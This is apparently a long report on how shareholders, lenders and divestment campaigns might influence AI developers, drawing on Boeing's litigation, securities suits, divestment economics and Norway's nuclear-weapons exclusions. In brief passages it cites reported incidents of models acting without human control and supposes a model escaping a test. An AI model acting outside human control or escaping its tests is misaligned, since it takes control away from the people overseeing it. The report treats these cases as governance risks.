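Judge Morgan Zurn let the oversight claim against the directors proceed on both parts of the test in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). No board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The first crash was an unmistakable warning, which the funds said the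 directors ignored.

The parties settled two months after the ruling. The directors' insurers paid the full $237.5 million, which went to Boeing after fees and expenses, according to HeraldNet. Boeing had agreed to pay about ten times as much to settle with the Justice Department. In the shareholder settlement, Boeing also promised to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns, keep at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that helped negotiate these terms for the funds, lists them in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

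The settlement may not have made Boeing's planes much safer. The board had set up a safety committee in August 2019, before the funds sued. In January 2024, two years after the settlement, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The settlement put people with relevant knowledge on the board and gave employees a way to raise concerns, but it could not guarantee good work in the factory.

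Alphabet's settlement over competition law affects more of the company's daily work. Besides creating the risk committee, Alphabet agreed to have compliance staff work with product teams before new products launch, according to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). It also agreed to preserve employees' chat messages that may be needed in litigation. By default, it keeps chat messages for only 24 hours. The settlement may be the closest that shareholders have come to changing how a frontier AI developer releases products, although the suit had nothing to do with AI safety.

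### Applying the oversight test to AI

A shareholder would have a good argument that model safety is "mission critical" to a company like Anthropic. Showing that a board had no system for overseeing safety would be harder. The charter of Alphabet's risk committee omits AI, much as Boeing's committee charters omitted airplane safety, but Alphabet can still point to its full board's discussions of AI.

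The second part of the test looks more promising, because AI developers have now had warnings. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits cite reports that several developers were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models acted without human control. A board that hears about such an event and does nothing before a worse one follows would be in a similar position to Boeing's directors between the two crashes.

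The plaintiffs would still have to show bad faith, which is easiest when directors knowingly let a company break the law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board had paid little attention to cybersecurity, but the judge found no sign that it had knowingly allowed the company to act illegally. For years, few safety laws applied to AI developers. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so directors who knowingly let their company ignore its own framework would be easier to sue.

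A derivative suit requires that the company has lost money, which may explain why the first ones over AI concern copyright and privacy, where developers already face large claims. Shareholders have accused executives at Microsoft and the software company Adobe of failing to disclose how the companies train their models. In ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI*, the law professor Ann Lipton suggests that these suits may be "feelers" to see how courts respond. In November 2026 a shareholder accused Alphabet's board of ignoring signs that the company was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

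Successful oversight suits have tended to follow what Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, call a "corporate trauma". Suing after the harm is tolerable when the company can survive it and learn from it. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, a payment from the directors' insurers to the developer would not help the victims. Oversight suits can therefore reduce the risk of such a catastrophe only by frightening directors beforehand or by forcing changes after a smaller accident.

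### Misleading statements

In a securities fraud suit, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to them, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The statement can be about anything that matters to the share price, including safety.

The largest current case over a frontier developer's AI claims was brought by a Michigan pension fund against Microsoft and four executives. City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that they exaggerated the commercial success of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and played down concerns about the company's dealings with OpenAI and other AI developers. Critics call those dealings circular because Microsoft invests in companies that promise to buy its cloud services. In January 2026 Microsoft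 disclosed that customers had bought only 15 million Copilot subscriptions for a product with more than 450 million business users. It also said that diverting computing power to Copilot and AI research had slowed the growth of its cloud business. The shares fell 10% the next day. South Korea's National Pension Service now leads the case, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026).

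One of the fund's arguments could apply directly to safety. Microsoft had warned investors that poor AI practices could lead to products that failed to work or that "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society". The fund says this was misleading because Microsoft already had some of the problems it described as mere possibilities. Shareholders could make the same complaint about a developer that warned its models might escape from a test when one already had.

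Alphabet settled a similar lawsuit for $350 million in 2024. In 2018 Google found a software fault that had exposed the private data of users of Google+, its social network, but Alphabet told investors that the risks to its business had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed in 2021.

No securities suit over a frontier developer's safety claims appears to have become public by early December 2026. OpenAI had no public share price that could fall, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only a few weeks. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague promises, such as that a company takes safety seriously. A false but precise claim, such as that the company ran a certain test before every release, would be much riskier.

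Anthropic's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning about existential risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. These disclosures protect the company because an investor could hardly claim to have thought the technology harmless. They would not excuse a false statement about a particular model or incident, however, and investors who sue over errors in a registration statement do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

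A successful securities suit compensates people who traded at the wrong price. The company or its insurers usually pay, so the remaining shareholders bear some of the cost. Any safety benefit comes before a suit, when lawyers check what a company publishes. They may make the company more honest about accidents, or advise it to make fewer testable safety promises.

### Suits to enforce a public purpose

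Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022), only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance that purpose against profit, and the directors owe no such duty to the public. People who fear harm from a model but own no shares have to rely on other laws. The four nonprofits, for example, are seeking an injunction against five developers under California's unfair competition law.

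Section 367 of the Delaware Code, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), also requires plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Two percent of the company was worth roughly $28 billion at the offer price, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, which a small foundation could own. OpenAI has not listed, and 2% of it would cost about $25 billion at the valuation it was seeking in October, so only its largest backers could qualify.

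No shareholder lawsuit over AI risk appears to have succeeded. Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first decision on public benefit corporations only in July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The case concerned MPower, which lends to international students. Two lenders offered it urgent financing on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

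Judge Nathan Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Delaware law protects directors of a public benefit corporation if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook noted that the shareholders had complained only about the search for a better deal and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the company's purpose or the other people affected.

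A shareholder who objected to a dangerous release would face the same obstacle. If Anthropic's directors read the safety tests, discussed them and released the model anyway, the law would probably protect them unless the decision was absurd. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a further protection for directors who have no conflict of interest, which makes it difficult to win damages from them for balancing competing interests poorly.

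These rules would also protect a cautious board. If Anthropic delayed a model and investors sued over the lost revenue, they would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the delay. Public benefit law may therefore do more for safety by protecting directors who choose caution than by helping shareholders sue those who don't.

### Rules that keep shareholders out of court

Oversight suits depend on internal documents. The pension funds that sued Alphabet first used their right to inspect company records, and Cook faulted MPower's shareholders for not doing so. In March 2025 Delaware limited this right mainly to formal records such as board minutes and presentations. Minutes that never mention safety can still support a claim that the board had no oversight system. But warnings about a model may exist only in staff emails or chats, which shareholders will now find harder to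 obtain before they sue.

Texas has gone further with a 2025 law that lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before filing a derivative suit, sets stricter standards for complaints and narrows inspection rights, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* puts the cost of meeting SpaceX's 3% minimum at about $53 billion at the listing price. Deminor finances investor lawsuits, so it has an interest in the matter, but its arithmetic is right. Pension officials think only Elon Musk is likely to own enough. The New York fund that led the Boeing case held about 0.2% of Boeing and its Colorado partner held far less, so neither could have sued under SpaceX's rule.

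SpaceX requires shareholders to arbitrate securities claims. If arbitration is unavailable, the claims go to a federal court in Houston or, failing that, to a local state court. Shareholders have waived their right to a jury, and the ban on class actions appears to apply in every forum, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026). Class actions make it worthwhile for lawyers to pursue many small losses together. An investor who lost $1,000 of a $10,000 stake in SpaceX because the company hid an accident at xAI would spend more than the $1,000 pursuing the claim alone. Private arbitration also makes the public less likely to see the evidence.

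Delaware gives companies less freedom to do this. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that companies may require certain securities claims to be brought in federal court, and SpaceX's rules go considerably further, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). A 2025 amendment to Delaware law requires companies that restrict where shareholders can sue to allow suits in at least one court in the state. Anthropic therefore probably could not copy SpaceX's arbitration clause without reincorporating outside Delaware.

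## How selling shares is supposed to change a company

Investors who cannot outvote a founder or win in court can still sell their shares. A sale on the stock exchange takes no money from the company, so a seller who hopes to change its conduct has to rely on the sale's indirect effects.

When a group of investors sells its shares in an AI developer, other investors have to buy them. Those investors already own about as much of the company as they want, so they buy more only at a lower price. At that price, each dollar buys a larger claim on future profits, so the buyers can expect a higher return. That expected return is the company's cost of capital, the minimum return a project must earn to be worth funding. If the cost of capital rises from 9% to 10%, a data centre that would earn 9.5% a year is no longer worth building, and the company grows more slowly.

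Selling shares doesn't put financial pressure on a company if the share price barely moves or if the company doesn't need outside money. Even if it does, the company may respond by cutting the projects that the sellers wanted it to keep.

### How many investors have to leave

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, gave the first formal model of the process. If "green" investors refuse to own polluters, the remaining investors must each hold more of the polluters' shares, and they demand a higher return for the extra risk. This makes capital more expensive for polluters. A polluter can avoid this by cleaning up, and will do so if the more expensive capital would cost it more than the clean-up. Using what they considered realistic numbers, Heinkel and colleagues found that green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any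 polluter would reform, while green investors at the time controlled at most 10%.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have since put a number on the rise in the cost of capital, and it is tiny. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, start from the same idea, that the remaining investors must be paid to hold more. Their approximation is:

rise in the cost of capital ≈ M × D × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

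M is the extra return that investors normally earn for holding shares instead of safe assets, D is the excluded companies' share of the stock market, and g is the share of all investors' wealth held by those who divest. The last term depends on r, the correlation between the excluded shares and the rest, which is 1 if they always move together. Strictly, the formula gives the change in the gap between the excluded companies' cost of capital and everyone else's.

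The fraction g/(1 − g) measures how much more the remaining investors have to hold. If 2% leave, the other 98% must increase their holdings by about 2%, but if half leave, those who stay must double theirs. The term 1 − r² measures how much of the excluded shares' risk is specific to them. If it were zero, investors would treat the two groups of shares as interchangeable and the price would not move.

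For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen treat as "dirty" the American companies left out of the FTSE4Good, an ethical index. These companies make up 27% of the market, and their returns have a correlation of 0.93 with those of the rest. The market risk premium (M) is 6% a year, and ethical funds hold about 2% of the money in mutual funds. With these figures, they estimate that divestment raises the dirty companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A $10 billion project would have to earn an extra $440,000 a year to cover the increase.

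The same formula shows how many investors would have to leave to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point. Dividing 1% by 6% × 0.27 × (1 − 0.93²) gives about 4.6, so g/(1 − g) must equal 4.6, which makes g about 82%. The owners of 82 of every 100 dollars would have to refuse the shares, leaving the other 18 dollars to hold them all. The full model, without the approximation, puts the figure at 84%, according to Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*

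AI developers may be more exposed than this suggests, because they are large, volatile and less like the rest of the market. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that they make up a fifth of the market, have a correlation of 0.8 with other shares and are one and a half times as volatile as the market. In the full formula, the greater volatility multiplies the result by 1.5 squared, or 2.25.

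| Share of investors' wealth that leaves | Rise with Berk and van Binsbergen's inputs (basis points) | Rise with the illustrative AI inputs (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 |
| 33% | 11 | 48 |
| 50% | 22 | 97 |
| 82% | 100 | 443 |

With the AI inputs, about half of all investors would have to leave to produce a one-point rise, which is much less than 82% but still far more than any campaign could achieve. The third row uses the highest estimate Berk and van Binsbergen found for ethical investors' share, which comes from the industry's own lobby groups.

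### Why the effect could be larger

The formula assumes that all remaining investors are willing to buy the shares that others sell. But an index fund that tracks the whole market does not increase its stake when an ethical investor sells, so the buyers have to be investors who actively choose their shares.

Suppose investors with 10% of all wealth sell their shares in a company. If all the other investors buy, each needs to increase its holding by only a ninth. But if index funds hold 81 of the remaining 90 percentage points and don't buy more, the investors with the other nine must take on all the shares, and each more than doubles its holding. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) models this difference. In the model, ethical investors gradually exclude 50 of 500 companies. The cost of capital for the worst polluters rises by only 1 to 2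 basis points when active buyers are plentiful, but by 18 to 24 when they are scarce. In the second case, share prices fall by 2.8% to 6.3%. If ethical investors control 30% of the market, the cost of capital rises by 41 to 49 basis points.

The effect grew again when the excluded companies shared a risk of their own. Cheng and colleagues estimated a rise of 93 to 136 basis points when the companies shared a severe risk from climate policy. AI developers also share risks, such as a new licensing law or a collapse in demand for AI, so the investors left holding their shares could not diversify those risks away. Divestment from AI should therefore work better than divestment from an assortment of disliked companies, but it would still require a very large number of sellers.

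Evidence from actual markets is mixed. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk in which alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than others, as the theory predicts for shares that many investors avoid. But some of that return may have been compensation for other risks, such as lawsuits against tobacco companies. Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies entering or leaving the FTSE4Good index. Joining raised the share price by about 0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study was unlikely to find a large effect, because the largest fund tracking such an index held $12 billion in a $50 trillion market.

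### The boycott of South Africa

The campaign against apartheid was a much larger test. From the 1970s, American universities, churches, cities and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and many companies left the country. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan examined how share prices responded to announcements of political pressure, shareholder pressure and corporate withdrawals, and found little discernible effect on the value of the banks and companies involved.

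Their explanation is that South Africa was a very small part of these companies' business. That limits how far the result applies to AI. An American carmaker could leave South Africa with little change to its business, but Anthropic would have little business left if it gave up frontier models. A developer would therefore resist a campaign harder, and investors would have more reason to react if the campaign looked likely to succeed.

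The study also measures only financial effects. Many campaigners wanted the boycott to isolate the South African government or persuade Congress to impose sanctions, which Congress did in 1986. Share prices cannot show whether the boycott contributed to either outcome.

### Whether to sell at all

An investor who sells gives up a vote, and Broccardo, Hart and Zingales argue in *Exit versus Voice* (2022) that voting is usually more effective than selling. Their model assumes that a company can prevent some harm at a cost and that shareholders care at least slightly about other people. Suppose a developer could spend $60 million to prevent $100 million of harm to the public. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $60, while society would gain a net $40 million. If that shareholder values a dollar of benefit to strangers at even a hundredth of a cent, society's gain is worth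 $4,000 to them, so they vote for prevention.

Investors need a much stronger motive to sell than to vote. One small investor's sale changes almost nothing, so only those who care a great deal will sell, and other investors will buy their shares. Broccardo and colleagues find that selling works better than voting only when most investors are entirely selfish. Selling can even do harm by pushing a company into a reform that costs more than it is worth.

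Broccardo and colleagues' result depends on a binding vote, which American shareholders do not have on such questions. They also say that voting is useless where one person holds a majority of the votes, citing Mark Zuckerberg. Among the listed developers, only Microsoft comes close to meeting their conditions. They predict that founders may also write unequal voting rights into the charter if they expect shareholder pressure. The case for voting rather than selling is therefore weakest at the companies where investors have the most reason to be frustrated.

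Selling shares could also backfire if it raises a company's cost of capital, as intended. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) found that when high-polluting companies faced a higher cost of capital, they polluted more for each unit they produced. Cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off over many years, and a higher cost of capital makes distant profits less attractive. In the 2026 version of the study, a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales, according to Powell. Low-polluting companies hardly responded to cheaper capital, because they had little pollution left to cut.

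The same reasoning could apply to testing an AI model. Suppose a developer can earn $10 billion next year from a hurried release or $11 billion the year after from a better-tested one. Waiting is worth more if its cost of capital is 9%, but the hurried release is worth more if it is 11%. The largest training runs and data centres also cost money now and pay off later, though, so a higher cost of capital would discourage them too. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough increase shrinks a polluter and its total emissions. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger at an AI developer.

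A third option is to keep investing in the industry but only in companies that behave better. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2023), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, compare blanket exclusion to paying a manager a flat salary, since the company gets the same treatment whatever it does. An investor who promises to buy a company's shares if it reforms gives it a reason to reform, but buying them also helps a harmful business expand. Edmans and his coauthors think exclusion suits products such as controversial weapons, whose harm is hard to reduce, and conditional investment suits industries where managers can reduce the harm.

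The case for investors to choose among companies within an industry, rather than leave the industry, is stronger when customers can switch between those companies. Powell reports a calculation by Hartzmark and Shue for two imaginary companies, in which moving capital out of a dirty industry slightly raised total emissions, while moving it to cleaner companies in the same industry lowered them. Cement buyers can switch to another cement maker, but they cannot use software instead. Businesses can switch between AI models fairly easily, so a careful developer with cheaper capital might take customers from a careless one.

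Investors have difficulty telling which AI developers are careful. They can measure a cement maker's emissions, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models its safety committee delayed. Companies may also doubt investors' promise to reward reform. In a revised version of their paper, Edmans and colleagues find that an investor who cares too strongly about the harm will not invest even after a company improves, so a company that expects this has no reason to improve. This applies to investors who think nobody should build frontier AI.

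### Price and stigma

Campaigners often also want to damage a company's reputation. That damage does not depend on how many shares investors sell. A university that sells $1 million of Microsoft stock cannot move the price, but its announcement may reach a legislator or a researcher who is choosing between job offers. A pension fund that quietly sells $1 billion puts a little pressure on the price but does not affect the company's reputation.

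Broccardo and colleagues, who otherwise favour voting, think selling shares spreads news better. Reporters cover a shareholder vote twice at most, when filers announce it and when the company counts it, but each well-known institution that joins a divestment campaign makes a new story. Social pressure can also move people who do not care about the issue, and the campaigns over nuclear weapons and fossil fuels both relied heavily on such pressure. Broccardo and colleagues warn that a campaign's success in stigmatising a company is not evidence that its cause is good.

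Stigma can also eventually lower the share price, if it leads to regulation or drives away staff and so reduces expected profits. The lower expected profits would reduce the price even if no investor had sold on principle.

### Which developers need outside money

Alphabet could pay for its own expansion in 2025. It generated $164.7 billion in cash from its business and put $91.4 billion into data centres and other capital projects, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. It also spent $45.7 billion buying back shares and paid $10 billion in dividends. A company that buys more shares than it issues gains from a low share price, because the same money buys more shares.

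By June 2026 Alphabet was selling shares instead, in the $84.75 billion offering to pay for AI computing, so a lower share price would have reduced the amount it raised. If a one-point rise in the cost of capital cuts a share price by about 20%, the 0.44 basis point rise that Berk and van Binsbergen estimate would have cost Alphabet roughly $75 million. The price falls that Cheng and colleagues calculate when buyers are scarce would have cost it between $2.4 billion and $5.3 billion. Even the larger sum is less than Alphabet spends on buybacks in two months, so the company would probably have gone ahead with the offering.

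Microsoft and Meta can also finance much of their investment themselves. Microsoft's operations generated about $136 billion in cash in the year to June 2025, roughly twice what it spent on property and equipment. Meta's generated about $116 billion in 2025, when its capital spending was about $72 billion. SpaceX can support xAI with money from its listing and income from rockets, satellites and computing power.

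Anthropic depended on investors until very recently. By Zinner's figures, the roughly $117 billion it kept from its listing and private sale would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027 and leave about $46 billion. Refusing to buy Anthropic's shares now would therefore have little effect for at least a year. But Anthropic has roughly $830 billion of further commitments, and if its revenue grows too slowly to meet them, it will need investors again.

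OpenAI is the developer most exposed to investors refusing to fund it. It went back to investors in September 2026, six months after raising $122 billion, and had to accept a smaller target and a lower valuation. The model of Heinkel and colleagues suggests that refusal affects a private company more because fewer investors share the risk. But the investors who held back that autumn doubted that OpenAI would make enough money. When investors refuse on principle, the expected profits stay the same, so others have more reason to take their place. Berk and van Binsbergen expect others to step in whenever a project is profitable. They think ethical investors achieve more by funding useful work that would otherwise lose money, which in AI could include safety research that no developer can sell.

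### Lenders, suppliers and governments

Lenders have an advantage over shareholders because a company never has to repay its shares, but it must repay its loans and bonds and often has to borrow again to do so. In 1985, Chase Manhattan and other American banks stopped renewing short-term loans to South Africa, largely because they feared losing their money, and the government had to suspend repayments within weeks. Edmans and colleagues say their argument for conditional investment also covers loans, so a bank could offer to finance only developers that meet a safety standard.

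Borrowing also brings in investors who may not know they are financing AI. In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and agreed to build a data centre in Louisiana through a venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl owns a majority stake. A pension fund that sold its Meta shares could still hold that debt through an ordinary bond fund.

Suppliers are harder to discourage than other investors because they profit from sales as well as shares. A chipmaker such as Broadcom can accept a poor return on its Anthropic shares if the investment helps it sell chips, so it may invest just when others demand higher returns. But supplier finance is limited. After their November purchases, Google and AMD had only $12.5 billion left to provide between them under their existing agreements.

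Government funds could help or hinder a campaign to sell shares. Those of the United Arab Emirates helped fill the gap in OpenAI's latest round, and a state that wants access to advanced AI may care little about the return. Norway's oil fund publishes all its holdings, so anyone can check whether it has kept a promise to sell. Broccardo and colleagues consider that an advantage because, once a campaign has made some companies reform, its supporters are tempted to move their money to the more profitable companies that have not.

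### What leaving out AI would cost an index investor

To divest from AI developers, someone who saves through an index fund would have to switch to a fund that excludes them. Under the table's assumptions, including that developers make up a fifth of the market, the new fund would earn two percentage points less than the index in a year when developers' shares beat the rest of the market by ten points, and two points more in a year when they lagged by ten. The fund's return would differ from the index's by nearly three points or more in about one year in three.

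Over the long run, the expected cost of selling should be much smaller, unless AI shares keep returning more than their prices imply. But fund managers and pension trustees answer for their results every year. Alphabet's share price more than tripled in the three years to the end of 2025, and trustees who had sold at the start would have had to explain the missed gain to their members.

The cost also depends on which companies the investor excludes. An investor who excludes only the companies that train frontier models can still hold the chipmakers and data centre owners that supply them. Excluding those suppliers too would remove much more of the market, and the fund would track the index less closely.

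## Nuclear-weapons divestment

For more than a decade, campaigners have asked investors to divest from companies that build nuclear weapons. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, publish the report series *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. Their researchers identify companies that make warheads or the missiles and submarines designed to carry them, then search filings and financial databases for the companies' owners and lenders. Campaigners take these lists to banks, insurers and pension funds and ask them to exclude the producers.

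The latest edition, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), names 25 nuclear-weapon producers and 301 institutions that financed them between January 2023 and September 2025. Investors held $709 billion of the producers' shares and bonds. Banks provided almost $300 billion in loans and underwriting (helping a company sell new shares or bonds).

Far less than this goes into nuclear weapons, because the list includes companies like Boeing and Airbus, which also make airliners. Muñoz and Snyder acknowledge this but argue that a loan for one purpose frees a company's other cash for weapons.

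The table combines their dollar figures with the numbers of institutions in this and earlier editions.

| Year | Institutions | Shares and bonds held | Loans and underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 306 | $461 billion | $286 billion |
| 2023 | 287 | $477 billion | $276 billion |
| 2024 | 260 | $514 billion | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 301 | $709 billion | $300 billion |

The number of institutions fell from 411 in the 2014 edition to 338 in the 2021 edition, before rising again in 2025. Malay Mail (2026) describes this rise as a reversal of years of decline.

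Neither the dollar total nor the number of institutions measures divestment well. When an investor sells, someone else buys, so the dollar total mostly follows share prices. Its jump in 2025 was probably due in large part to rearmament, which raised the price of defence shares. The number of institutions is more informative, but an investor is counted only if it has lent to a producer, underwritten its securities or owns at least 0.5% of its shares or bonds. A fund whose stake slips from 0.6% to 0.4% is no longer counted, even if it never decided to divest. The list of producers also changes, and the latest version adds two companies and removes one.

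Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held $273 billion of the total, or 39%. Most of their funds follow an index, so the campaign would have to persuade index providers or savers rather than the fund managers.

### Whether the treaty forbids finance

The campaigners also promote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021. It bans developing, making, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and the parties held their first review conference from November 30 to December 4, 2026, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). No nuclear power or NATO member has joined.

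The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does not mention finance, although some governments wanted it to during negotiations. It forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone, "in any way", to do what it bans. Campaigners read this as covering investment, and dozens of governments have interpreted a similar clause in the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a ban on investing in producers.

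The opposing view is that assistance in international law normally means knowingly making a real contribution. A bank that lends money for a missile factory clearly does this, but the case is much weaker for a pension fund that buys existing Boeing shares from another investor. A general loan to a company with a large civilian business falls in between.

For now, the answer would affect few investors. Muñoz and Snyder found that only three of the 301 institutions come from countries that have joined the treaty, and all three are South African.

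The treaty may have had more influence on investors it doesn't bind. In 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in nuclear weapons producers, although the Netherlands had refused to sign. One of ABP's tests for excluding a product was whether a global treaty aimed to eliminate it, and nuclear weapons now met that test. Muñoz notes in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of financiers fell by a quarter after the treaty took effect. But the number was already well below its 2014 level by then, and it rose in 2025 with the treaty still in force.

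### How Norway excluded the producers

The campaign most wanted other investors to copy Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund is worth about $2.1 trillion and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. ICAN (2026) told the Norwegian government that other investors use the fund's rules as a reference when writing their own.

A committee under the law professor Hans Petter Graver proposed the rules in 2003. The newspaper editorial *Politisering av fondet* (Skurdal, 2026) quotes the committee's reasons for excluding nuclear weapons. The committee accepted that, for special historical reasons, the nuclear powers could have such weapons without breaking international law. But it reasoned that Norway had none, wanted none and had worked for disarmament for decades, so not investing in the producers would be consistent. The exclusion therefore rested on Norwegian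 foreign policy as well as on the harm the weapons do, so anyone who thought that policy supported investing in the producers could challenge it.

Rules that took effect in 2004 barred Norway's sovereign wealth fund from investing in companies that make nuclear weapons or their key components, whatever else those companies sell. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to exclude. Norges Bank, the country's central bank, runs the fund and in recent years has made the final decision.

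ICAN lists 14 companies that Norway excludes from investment over nuclear weapons. Ten are American, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and the others are Airbus, Britain's BAE Systems, France's Safran and India's Larsen & Toubro. Norway excluded several of them in January 2006 and added three in 2024, including General Dynamics, which builds American missile submarines.

Some of these cases suggest that exclusion did little to change the companies' behaviour. Norway originally excluded Honeywell for work connected with nuclear testing. That work appears to have ended, but Honeywell remains on the list because it helps produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. In 2007, Norway excluded the company now called Aerojet Rocketdyne, the maker of the Minuteman and Trident missile engines. The defence company L3Harris bought it anyway in 2023, and Norway excluded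 L3Harris the following year.

### Why Norway suspended its rules

In April 2025 the Norwegian government proposed no change to the weapons rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *norways wealth fund will remain calm despite losses government says* (2025). The government later suspended the rules because of a dispute that began over Israel. In August Norway's wealth fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were being used in the Palestinian territories, and the United States objected publicly.

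The Council on Ethics was planning to examine technology companies next, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, over their work for the Israeli government. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, warned that the ethics rules could make Norway's oil fund sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shareholdings, and the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's annual budget, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) put the technology holdings at up to $230 billion.

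On November 4, 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules, as Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported. Three days later the government appointed a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, to review them. Until new rules are in place, the Council cannot recommend exclusions and Norges Bank cannot make them. The bank can still talk to companies, vote its shares and sell them within its ordinary mandate, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Existing exclusions remained in place.

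Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) reports that Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, said the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality". Hellestveit knew the Council's thinking first-hand, and Norges Bank would have made the final decision even if the Council had recommended a sale. But Stoltenberg claimed only that a sale was possible, and the fund had just sold Caterpillar on the Council's advice.

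The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* lists AI among the reasons the Council might eventually have recommended excluding large technology companies. Microsoft had switched off some services to the Israeli military weeks before the vote, so the Council might have treated it more leniently than the others. Arild Hermstad, who leads Norway's Greens, said the suspension showed that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

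### What the review recommended

Gjedrem's committee reported on October 15, 2026. It proposed letting the fund own a nuclear weapons producer if the company's home country is both a NATO ally and a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to 凤凰网's *挪威拟放宽主权财富基金投资限制，或重新向核武器制造商开放* (2026). That 1968 treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits its members to work towards disarmament. Under the proposed rule, the fund could again invest in the American companies, BAE Systems and Safran. Larsen & Toubro would stay excluded because India is neither an ally nor a recognised nuclear power. The committee would keep the bans on makers of chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

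The Council would still assess companies but would permanently lose the right to recommend excluding them. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that Norges Bank would do more of the follow-up with companies.

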